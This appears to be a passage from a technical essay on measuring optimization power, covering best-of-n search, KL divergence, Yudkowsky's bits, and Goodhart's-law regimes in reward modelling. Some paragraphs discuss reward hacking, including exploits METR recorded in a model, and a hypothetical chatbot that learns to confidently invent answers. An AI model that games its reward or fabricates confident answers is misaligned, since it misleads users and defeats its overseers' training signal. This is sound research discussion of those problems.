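The theorem requires a very large bonus for exploring, but Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same decline in experiments with much smaller bonuses. The decline can't last forever, because earlier work they cite proves that UCT converges on the best move as search grows without limit. They also did not show the decline in a real game, although 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. They advise users to plot performance against computing time before relying on the method. That check is useful because the effect of extra computing time varies from case to case, and it would be pointless if extra time improved performance by definition.

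So a larger search always does better by the ordering it uses if it keeps everything a smaller search would have found and chooses accurately among the results, but this does not hold for all searches.

### When training produces the searcher

Training a neural network complicates things further, because one search produces a system that may itself search. Training searches for a network that gets a high reward or a low *loss* (a measure of error). The finished network may then act in situations where nobody calculates either. There can be three different orderings: the one used in training, the one the network has come to pursue, and the one its evaluator cares about.

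Suppose a chatbot's training rewards accurate answers, on questions where accurate answers also sound confident. The network might learn to sound confident. The user's ordering, the training reward's and the learned one all agree during training, so nobody notices. Then a user asks a question whose answer nobody knows. The user would prefer an honest "nobody knows", and the training reward would score it higher, but the chatbot confidently invents an answer. Giving it more time to think might make the invention more convincing, which would be a gain on the learned ordering and a loss on the other two.

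Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to the belief that this doesn't happen. Their *objective satisfaction assumption* is that the model that comes out of training is among the best possible by the standard of its objective, as judged in the situations it will meet in the real world. They argue that the assumption fails in all realistic conditions, as one step in a case for limiting optimization. The gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss has three parts:

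- *Approximation error* is the gap between the best model that the network could represent and the best possible model.
- *Estimation error* is the gap between the model that does best on the training data and the best model that the network could represent.
- *Optimization error* is the gap between the model that training actually found and the model that does best on the training data.

All three gaps are measured in real-world loss. Suppose the best possible image classifier has a 2% error rate on real-world images, the best one the network could represent has a 3% error rate, and the one that does best on the training data has a 6% error rate. If training stops early and produces a classifier with a 5% error rate, the approximation error is 1 point, the estimation error is 3 points, and the optimization error is *minus* 1 point. The total is 3 points.

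The minus sign conflicts with the paper, because Maier and colleagues treat all three parts as never negative. That is true of approximation and estimation error, but the third part can be negative. The model that does best on the training data need not do best in the real world, so a less thorough search can find one that does better there. The correction hardly affects their conclusion, because the assumption holds only if the parts cancel exactly, and nobody has a reason to expect that.

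It matters more for the reply. Training the classifier until it did as well as possible on the training data would have raised its real-world error rate from 5% to 6%. People would ordinarily call both the training loss and the real-world loss "the objective", yet more search would have improved the first and worsened the second, regardless of what the network had learned to pursue.

Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential part, because limited data change the objective itself. A network trained to recognize insects may learn to detect leaves instead, since insects in photographs usually sit on them, and then fail when an insect appears elsewhere. Many rules fit any finite set of training data, and most of them give wrong results outside it.

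They also mention a complication that they leave out of their main argument. A deployed system can change the world that supplies its data, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. The ranking of possible models then changes during the search, and without a fixed ranking it isn't clear what would count as a steady gain.

### Reward and what the network pursues

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal, even though the training maximizes reward. In the kind of training he considers, reward determines how the network changes. It doesn't follow that the network represents reward, or that it would choose reward over the things that led to reward during training.

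Turner defines a *reward optimizer* by what it chooses when it can have either the reward or the outcome that was rewarded, but not both. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza is a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers receiving the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. It doesn't need an explicit representation of reward to meet this definition. Turner expects that agents trained this way will mostly not come to value reward for its own sake.

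The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In September 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't build a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern has argued the opposite for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when each side is right. An algorithm that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is literally selecting by predicted reward.

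Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring, is weaker evidence against Turner than it seems, though critics also cite it. A model could exploit the flaw because it pursues reward, or because training reinforced a habit of exploiting such flaws. The exploits that METR recorded in GPT-5.6 Sol fit both explanations. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to offer the model a choice like the one between the pizza and the reward, in a setting where old habits don't already determine the answer. This would apply Yudkowsky's test, which is to infer the target from some of the behaviour and see whether it predicts the rest.

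### Which ordering is the optimizer's own

For best-of-n, "the optimizer's own ordering" can only mean the score that the program uses to choose among its draws, which an engineer can read in the code before running the search. The gain on that score follows mathematically from independent draws and an accurate choice of the best, so no experiment is needed to establish it. It still isn't true by definition, because the definition of the ordering doesn't mention the results. An engineer does have to check whether a particular program meets those two conditions.

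In reinforcement learning, "the optimizer" could mean the training algorithm or the trained network. The training algorithm searches over networks, and its own ordering ranks them by the reward they earn in training. Each training step may still fail to produce a gain on that ordering, because it relies on a limited sample of behaviour. The trained network chooses actions, and its own ordering, if it has one, is whatever it learned to pursue. "More optimization" can likewise mean longer training or more thinking time for the finished network, and if one of these increases the training reward, that is no evidence that the other will.

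For a deployed agent, the training reward is part of its history. The agent may still contain a search with an explicit score, for example if it drafts 16 answers and sends the one that a reward model rates highest, and the reply then applies to that step. For everything else the agent does, we have to infer the ordering from behaviour and test it on new cases. If the inferred ordering predicts well, the reply makes a real claim about the agent, namely that more time or computing power will get it more of the same thing. If no ordering predicts well enough to be worth specifying, the agent has no ordering of its own in any useful sense, so the reply doesn't apply.

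## Whether fixing the ordering fixes one number

Suppose a program runs best-of-n and nobody disputes its target, because an engineer has read in the code which score it uses to pick the winner. The reply then ranks such searches correctly, since more draws do better on that score than fewer. But the ranking doesn't determine an amount, because n, n² and log n all rise together and would give the same ranking. The reply uses n because the numbers of draws add when searches are pooled, and someone who combines searches in another way will choose a different measure.

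### Pooling and nesting

In *nesting*, one search chooses among the results of another. For example, 16 assistants each draw 16 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and an editor then keeps the best of those 16. The editor ends up with the highest-scoring of all 256 answers.

A best-of-n result ranks no higher than x with probability F(x)ⁿ. The chance that m independent best-of-n results all rank no higher than x is (F(x)ⁿ)ᵐ = F(x)ⁿᵐ, so the best of them is a best-of-nm result. Nesting selections in this way multiplies the numbers of draws, whereas pooling adds them. Since log nm = log n + log m, nesting adds their logarithms.

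Nesting obeys the same rules as laying rods end to end. The order of the two searches makes no difference, because nm = mn. Monotonicity holds because n is at least m exactly when nk is at least mk. The Archimedean condition holds because repeatedly nesting even best-of-2 in itself eventually exceeds any fixed number of draws. Positivity holds if we leave out best-of-1, which has only one result to choose from and so changes nothing. The logarithm of n is therefore an additive representation too, and choosing the logarithm's base amounts to choosing a unit.

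This gives two meanings to "twice as powerful as best-of-16": best-of-32 if doubling means pooling two copies of the search, or best-of-256 if it means nesting the search in itself. A single random draw counts as 1 on the pooling scale and 0 on the nesting scale. Both scales rank best-of-256 highest, then best-of-32, then best-of-16, so they differ only in the amounts they assign.

*BOND* (2024) describes a way to use nesting to train a language model so that one answer from it resembles the best of N answers from the original model. To keep N small, the method works in rounds, each of which trains the current model to imitate the best of 2 of its own answers. If the imitation were perfect, one answer after ten rounds would be as good as the best of 1,024 original answers. If each round takes about the same computation, the total effort grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number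 of original answers being matched, while drawing all n answers and keeping the best takes effort proportional to n.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about length. Brian Ellis suggested that one could combine two rods by placing them at right angles and measuring the distance between their free ends. Rods of 3 and 4 metres then combine to make 5 metres, so the squares of the lengths add instead of the lengths themselves (9 + 16 = 25). Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky agreed that this was an alternative way to combine lengths. Bozin (1998), in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement*, argues that it can't be one, because replacing one operation with another always changes more than the numbers assigned to a quantity.

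If Bozin is right, pooling and nesting measure two different quantities that happen to put best-of-n searches in the same order, whereas if Ellis is right, there is one quantity with two scales. Either way, "twice as much" optimization power has no meaning until someone specifies the operation.

A defender of the reply could say that pooling is the natural choice because n counts actual draws. That is a good reason if each draw costs money, but then the scale measures the cost of the search, and Yudkowsky deliberately kept power separate from the resources used to get it.

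### Three measures of the same searches

The other measures of best-of-n agree on the ranking but not on the amounts. With continuous scores, they give:

| Draws (n) | log₂ n | KL divergence (bits) | Mean Yudkowsky bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.56 | 8.84 |

The KL column is the earlier formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, divided by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. The last column is the average of Yudkowsky's measure over many runs. That measure gives an outcome at quantile u a score of −log₂(1 − u) bits. For a random draw, 1 − u is uniform between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers.

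The mean of the largest can be worked out using n light bulbs that start burning together and have exponential lifetimes averaging one year. Exponential means that an old bulb is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. With n bulbs burning, the first fails after an average of 1/n years, the next after another 1/(n − 1) years, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one year. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n years, which is the *harmonic number* of n. For 16 bulbs it is 3.38, and dividing by ln 2 gives 4.88 bits. Mroueh uses the same breakdown, which comes from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, to derive the KL formula.

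A random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, even though nothing has optimized it. Unlucky draws can't offset lucky ones, because no outcome scores below 0. The chance of scoring at least 1 bit is one in two, at least 2 bits is one in four, at least 3 bits is one in eight, and so on. These chances add up to 1, which is the mean number of whole bits, and the leftover fractions contribute the other 0.44.

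Altair noticed the problem in a footnote to *Draft introduction to optimization*. A random state has an even chance of beating the median, which scores 1 bit, so he calls 1 bit the "default" amount. (The mean is higher, at 1.44 bits, because some random states score much higher than the median.) He writes that the average state ought to score zero and the worst state less than zero, but that he expects people to care mainly about differences between states. In a companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, he suggests subtracting the average gain that the system makes by default. Subtracting 1.44 from the last column of the table gives 0, 3.43 and 7.39.

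The target ordering doesn't determine how much more powerful best-of-256 is than best-of-16. Best-of-256 has 16 times as many draws, twice the logarithm of the number of draws, 2.48 times the KL divergence, and 1.81 times the mean bits. The last ratio becomes 2.15 if we first subtract the 1.44 bits that a single random draw scores on average.

The measures agree much better on differences when n is large. Going from 16 draws to 256 adds 4 to log₂ n, 3.92 bits to the KL divergence and 3.96 to the mean bits. Each further doubling adds almost exactly 1 to all three. Most of the disagreement comes from the first few draws. Any of the three can therefore be used to find how many doublings separate two long searches, but the ratio of the two searches' scores depends on which measure is used.

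KL divergence isn't additive when searches are pooled or nested. The separate divergences of two best-of-16 searches sum to 5.29 bits, but pooling the searches gives 3.60 bits and nesting them gives 6.56. KL divergence is additive under a third way of combining them, in which the two searches run side by side on unrelated tasks and each keeps its own result.

### Armstrong's objections

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong criticized Yudkowsky's measure in 2012. Some of his objections concern goals of different difficulty, such as writing a brilliant sonnet on Earth or in the Andromeda galaxy, but others apply even when the target is fixed.

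One of these, which he credits to a reader, Tim Tyler, concerns an agent that has to print a whole number, prefers smaller ones, and prints 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, this is the best of 10¹⁰ outcomes and scores about 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same printout scores about 66 bits, even though the agent, the ordering and the result are the same and the task is no harder.

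As with the tidying robot, the difference in scores comes from the baseline, because a random printout is less likely to be 0 on the longer printer. Armstrong was less worried that an idiot king would score higher than a brilliant peasant, because he took the measure to describe how powerful something is in practice, and a king has more power than a peasant.

His main objection is that bits of optimization don't combine like entropy when the result is uncertain. Take eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. Reaching the outcome worth 7 scores 3 bits, and reaching the one worth 4 scores 1. Suppose an optimizer has an even chance of reaching either. If bits behaved like entropy, we would average the two scores and add 1 bit for the uncertainty between them, which gives 3. That can't be right, because an optimizer that reaches the best outcome every time also scores 3 bits.

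Averaging gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as reaching the outcome worth 6 for certain. But if the best outcome were worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble would be far better than a certain 6. If the second-best outcome were also raised, to ten trillion minus one, getting it for certain would be far better than the gamble. The order of the outcomes is the same in all three cases, so the bits are too, and they can't match the optimizer's preferences in every case.

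Armstrong also tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, and a random one has no chance of matching a guaranteed best outcome, so the guarantee scores infinitely many bits. Under averaging, a gamble that gives the best outcome one time in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the worst outcome otherwise would also score infinitely many bits. A commenter replied that the infinity is harmless because nobody achieves certainty, and that we can still measure what share of gambles have an expected value at least as high as the one achieved. The commenter acknowledged that this measure requires utilities. It also requires a rule for counting gambles.

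### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would use utilities. They considered a result by John Wentworth that turns utility into description length. It assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so each extra unit of utility shortens an outcome's code by exactly one bit. But the units of utility are arbitrary, and doubling every utility would double the number of bits.

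MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried replacing Yudkowsky's share of probability with a share of utility. Their formula measures every utility from the worst outcome and takes the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. However, an outcome that never happens can change the score. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the middle one scores 0 bits, because all the utility above the worst outcome comes from outcomes at least that good. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 0.58 bits. They write that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. By their formula, it instead pushes the score up toward Yudkowsky's original measure, but their reason for rejecting the formula still holds.

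They next wrote down what a good measure should do. It takes a baseline, the results of an action and a utility function, and should satisfy six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where the baseline had it.
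5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the weighted average of the two actions' scores.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

They proved that the first six requirements leave only expected utility, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and stretched or shrunk by some positive factor. The proof is short:

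1. By requirement 6, the score of an action is the average of the scores of the outcomes it might produce. Write v(x) for the score of producing outcome x for certain. The action's score is then the expected value of v.
2. By requirement 5, ranking actions by the expected value of v gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.
3. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two utility functions which rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. So v is the original utility function in different units.
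4. By requirement 4, the baseline's expected value of v is zero, which determines the constant.

The positive factor can depend on the baseline and the utilities. For example, one could divide by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Some clever choice of factor might still make the measure interesting, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the result as moderately strong evidence against finding one.

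The theorem needs one unstated exception, for optimizers that are indifferent between all outcomes. Such an optimizer has to score zero whatever it does. Any utility function approaches indifference as we shrink it toward zero, and by requirement 2 the shrinking doesn't change the score. Without the exception, requirement 1 would then make every score zero.

Yudkowsky's bits fail requirements 1, 4 and 5. Their example for requirement 5 uses the three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4:

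| Result | Expected utility | Mean bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.33 | 0.723 |
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.585 |
| An even gamble on the best and worst | 2 | 0.792 |

Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so it scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.585 bits. The best outcome scores log₂ 3, or 1.585, and the worst scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.792. The optimizer would prefer a guaranteed middle outcome to the gamble, but the gamble scores more bits.

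Subtracting the score of a random draw, as Altair suggests, makes this look worse. The certain outcome then gets a negative score even though the optimizer prefers it to the baseline, and the gamble gets a positive score even though it is worse than doing nothing.

Averaging bits treats the bit score as a utility function. In this example, the best outcome scores 1 bit above the middle one, which scores 0.585 bits above the worst, while the gaps in the optimizer's own utility function are 1 and 3. More generally, moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th adds 3.3 bits, as much as moving from the bottom to the 90th. An optimizer that mostly wants to avoid bad results will therefore often prefer an option with a lower average bit score.

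In the eight-outcome example, the reversal could be attributed to a separate evaluation ordering, the designer's true values. The reply can't use that explanation here, because bits and expected utility both respect the same target ordering and still rank the results differently.

Garrabrant's measure avoids the theorem by dropping the sixth requirement, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that its appeal may depend on how important one considers that requirement. A reader objected to the fourth and fifth requirements, using the example of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization if the job pays more. One reply was that measuring how hard an outcome is to bring about is reasonable, but that we might want to credit only useful optimization. Another was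 that these two requirements could probably be dropped if someone had an argument about what the measure should capture.

This is the main disagreement. Someone who thinks of power as difficulty has little reason to accept the fifth requirement, which the theorem needs, while someone who thinks of it as getting what one wants will probably accept all six and should then be content with expected utility. The six requirements also don't cover combining two optimizers, so they don't help us choose between pooling and nesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest that future work consider sequences of optimization, where it seems natural to require that independent events add up.

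### Does optimization need utilities?

Altair has taken both sides of this question. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, he imagined two optimizers that reach equally good outcomes, each with the same share of possible outcomes above it. The outcomes the first optimizer missed were only slightly better than the one it reached, while those the second missed were enormously better. The two score the same by rank, but he thought the first was more impressive because it had missed less.

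In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair distinguishes optimization from agency. Suppose a system prefers E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A, and is now in state C. It can choose a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. To decide, it needs to know how much better E is than D, and how much worse A is than B. An agent that plans under uncertainty therefore needs utilities. Natural selection doesn't make such comparisons, since mutations occur and some organisms die. Nor does gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which moves in a direction that lowers the loss. Altair counts both as optimization and says he has never needed to put weights on the ordering when studying it.

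Others in the discussion doubted that the distinction was so sharp. One said that a ball rolling down a hill might land in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and that these frequencies could serve as weights. They granted that measuring a system against weights taken from its own behaviour is a bit circular. Altair answered that he was working with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so the question of frequency doesn't arise.

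That answer is sound for two deterministic systems that each end in a single state, because an ordering is then enough to say which did better. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* argues that an ordering can be insufficient even for deterministic systems if we care about the whole path. Suppose two gardeners each look after a plot for three years, and its condition is ranked each year from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The first plot goes from 8 to 8 to 1, and the second stays at 5. Comparing the best years or the middle-ranking years favours the first gardener, while comparing the worst years or the final years favours the second. We can't average the ranks, because they don't show how much better one condition is than another.

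In a footnote, the post quotes Altair's view that one never needs to combine states along a path, because the value of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values remembering a beautiful garden, the memory is part of its final state. This view works for a rocket that has to bring a sample back to Earth, but less well for a hospital patient, who has a reason to care how the weeks before recovery went even if they leave no trace.

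The post's solution is to convert ranks into bits and add them up over time, possibly discounting later times. It notes that this turns optimization into maximizing a reward, and concludes that the ordering-only definition may not be very useful. That conclusion is too strong for single outcomes, and for pairs of searches where one stochastically dominates the other. In other cases, someone has to specify how far apart the outcomes are, and distances measured in bits reflect how rare the outcomes are, not how much the optimizer cares about them.

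### Comparing different kinds of search

Best-of-n searches never run into this last problem among themselves. Nor do quantilizers, since picking from a smaller top fraction dominates picking from a larger one. The trouble comes when we compare the two kinds. Suppose that a quantilizer picks at random from the top eighth of the baseline, and that best-of-16 uses the same continuous score:

| | Best-of-16 | Top-eighth quantilizer |
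|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (bits) | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| Mean Yudkowsky bits | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Chance of reaching the top eighth | 88.2% | 100% |
| Chance of reaching the top hundredth | 14.9% | 8.0% |

The quantilizer is further from the baseline, but best-of-16 scores more bits. Neither dominates the other, because the quantilizer never returns a mediocre result, while best-of-16 is more likely to return an outstanding one.

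A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested a common unit that might settle such cases: the number of random draws, with the best one kept, that would best explain an optimizer's results. Matching the quantilizer to best-of-n in this way gives about 15 draws. Matching their mean quantiles also gives 15, but matching their mean bits gives about 12, and matching their KL divergences gives about 21. "Equivalent draws" is an easy unit to understand, but the conversion depends on which feature of the results we match.

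Another family of searches multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by e^(k × value), as in the example with the two trains. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this family with best-of-n. The two coincide if the value of an outcome at quantile u is ln u, because nuⁿ⁻¹ equals n × e^((n − 1) ln u). The same search then gets a different number depending on whether it is measured by n or k. Best-of-16 has k = 15, and a single random draw has n = 1 and k = 0.

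So the reply's ranking holds within each family and for some pairs from different families. The top-eighth quantilizer dominates best-of-8 and every smaller best-of-n search. But no finite number of draws dominates the quantilizer, since even best-of-1,000 has about a one in 10⁵⁸ chance of missing the top eighth. Almost anyone would call best-of-1,000 the stronger search, but that judgment depends on how much the tiny risk matters compared with the much better chance of an outstanding result, which the target ordering doesn't specify.

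## When a higher proxy score lowers true value

However we measure a search, the measurement doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off. The reply shows that more draws raise the proxy score, and a small KL divergence limits how far true value can move, but neither determines whether true value rises or falls. To determine that, we need a *linking premise*, a claim about how the target ordering and the evaluation ordering are related where proxy scores are high. People who think optimization power is relative to a target need one too, because on their view a gain on one target can bring a gain, a loss or no change on another. The eight-outcome example assumed that the top-scoring answer is worthless. For a real proxy, we have to derive the premise from assumptions about the proxy's errors, or measure how true value changes as the search gets stronger.

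### Normally distributed errors

Write the proxy M as the goal G (true value) plus an error X, so that M = G + X. Suppose G and X are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Measure each from its baseline mean, so that all three average zero. The mean true value of outcomes with proxy score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

Here Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The derivation is short:

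1. Let b = Cov(G, M)/Var(M), and let R = G − bM. R is the part of true value left over after subtracting b times the proxy.
2. The covariance of R and M is Cov(G, M) − b × Var(M), which is zero.
3. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so R averages zero at every proxy score.
4. G = bM + R, so outcomes with proxy score m have a mean true value of bm.

Take a goal and an error that are independent and each have variance 1. Then Cov(G, M) = 1, Var(M) = 2 and b = 1/2. Best-of-n gives:

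| Draws (n) | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Half of every gain on the proxy is noise, so a designer who takes the scores at face value will expect too much true value. But true value keeps rising with more search, so ranking these searches by mean true value gives the same order as ranking them by number of draws. Positivity and monotonicity therefore don't fail here, even on the evaluation ordering, and an imperfect proxy is not enough to support the objection.

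The slope b can be negative. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then b = −0.25, and true value falls from the second draw onward. A designer could discover this by grading a modest sample of ordinary outputs, because the relation is a straight line and has the same slope among ordinary outcomes as among extreme ones. If a proxy raises true value at first and lowers it later, the two can't be jointly Gaussian.

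### Four regimes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimization as accepting only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff, and then raising the cutoff. This is what a quantilizer does as its top fraction shrinks. They sort the results into four regimes according to what happens among the accepted outcomes:

| Regime | Correlation of proxy and goal | Mean true value |
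|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

Under these definitions, the strong regime is an extreme case of the weak one. The eight-outcome example is in the strong regime because the only answer that passes the highest cutoff has the lowest true value.

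In the Gaussian case, optimizing the proxy does not harm the designer as long as the goal varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this is true even if the goal and the error are correlated. Most outcomes above a high cutoff score only slightly above it, so the differences between their scores are small compared with the error. The proxy is then almost useless for choosing among them, as Goodhart's law predicts, but as a group they are still much better than the outcomes below the cutoff.

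Their example of the strong regime uses a *heavy-tailed* error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

In one version of the example, true value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. For an outcome with true value g, the chance of an error above x is e^(−g(x² − 1)), for any x of at least 1. The outcomes with the largest errors therefore tend to be the worthless ones. Over all outcomes, the chance of an error above x works out to 1/x². Raising the cutoff gives:

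| Cutoff | Share of baseline accepted | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12.7% | 1.82 |
| 6 | 3.6% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.003 |

At moderate cutoffs, many accepted outcomes pass because their true value is high. But the chance of a true value above m falls like e^(−m), much faster than the chance of an error above m, which falls like 1/m², so at high cutoffs nearly all accepted outcomes pass because of error. Someone who graded the top eighth of outcomes would find them far better than average and might reasonably, but mistakenly, decide to be more selective.

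Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because they measure selection by the size of the score. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x^(b − 1), mean true value above a high cutoff m is about 1/m^(b − 1), so it falls faster when b is larger and the tail is lighter. The share of outcomes above m is also about 1/m^(b − 1). If we measure selection by rank instead, as the reply does, the difference disappears, and the mean true value of the top thousandth is about 0.001 whatever the tail.

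### Errors unrelated to true value

The strong regime requires an error that depends on true value. If the error X is independent of true value, selecting for the proxy can't give a lower average true value than drawing at random. An outcome with true value g passes a cutoff m with probability P(X > m − g), which never falls as g rises. The same holds for best-of-n, because a higher proxy score always improves a draw's chance of being selected.

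More search can still undo the benefits of less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several kinds of independent error, most of them with a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1:

- With an exponentially distributed error, mean true value rises and then stays flat. Once the cutoff passes 1, raising it further doesn't change the mix of true values among accepted outcomes. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90.
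- With an error whose tail follows a power of x, mean true value rises and then falls back toward the 0.5 of a random draw. This happens even in a case where the correlation between proxy and goal starts above 0.9999. At very high cutoffs, an outcome passes only through an enormous error, and its true value makes almost no difference.
- With a log-normal error, their computations show a rise, a fall and then another rise, though they have no proof and warn that the computations may be unreliable.

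"On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment" calls Goodhart's law "strong" when the correlation between proxy score and true value turns negative among top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definition requires true value to drop below where it started. That never happens in the power-law case, so it is strong by the first definition but only weak by the second.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang then let the error depend on true value. They construct a proxy whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, yet selecting for higher proxy scores eventually drives mean true value to minus infinity. This happens because the tail of the error gets slightly heavier as true value falls, so bad outcomes dominate at extreme scores. Checking the proxy for bias and average accuracy at every level of true value would not reveal the problem.

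In a simulation from the same paper, a simple recommender system adjusts its suggestions according to what a user asks for, and the user's stated wishes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy models the user correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the version with the highest proxy score can fall far short of the best on the goal even when the correlation is 0.8.

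### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point will stay where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this approach can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

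Suppose the chance that a baseline output scores above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, so that the mean score is 2. Outputs scoring above 10,000 come up once in 100 million. A policy that produces them once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, has a mean score of about 22. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.01 nats, a small fraction of the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. Moving the threshold to a million, and producing such outputs once in 100,000 times, gives the same gain for about 0.00015 nats. In general, the cost of raising the chance of a score above t to c/t is roughly

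(c/t) × ln(c/(t × P(M > t)))

For a heavy-tailed proxy score, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the mean score still rises by at least c. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high mean proxy score with almost no KL divergence.

If true value has light tails, the square-root bound applies to it, so a policy this close to the baseline can barely change the mean true value. The result is therefore "catastrophic" in the sense that none of the apparent improvement is real, though the model does not become worse than the one the developers began with. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may well find other policies, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

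Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty lets mean true value grow without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound. This can fail if the error depends on true value. In their example, true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and unbiased at every true value. Yet at high cutoffs, almost all the accepted outcomes have true values between −1 and 1 and large positive noise, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than a noise term of 10. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of mean true value as 0. It should be 1, because outcomes in that range with true values just below 1 need the least noise to pass. The example still shows that independence matters,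 since mean true value stops growing in either case.

They also scored 16,000 short outputs of Llama 7B-chat with a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normal. They then searched for strings that would score unusually well. The best one was so improbable under the original model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from that model, and the policy's mean score would rise by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the score is light-tailed, though the search couldn't cover every string. A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is also light-tailed. If it is, heavy tails don't explain why OpenAI's reinforcement learning eventually made results worse. They think the more likely cause is that the errors of reward models depend on true value.

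### What the proxy leaves out

An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), shows that true value can decline even when the proxy has no random error. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can always get a little more of what the proxy rewards by giving up something it omits. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

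Their example is a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true value of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the recommender shifts resources toward those two, true value first rises, reaching 20 when all four amounts equal 5, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. True value then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero, if zero is the lowest they can go. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

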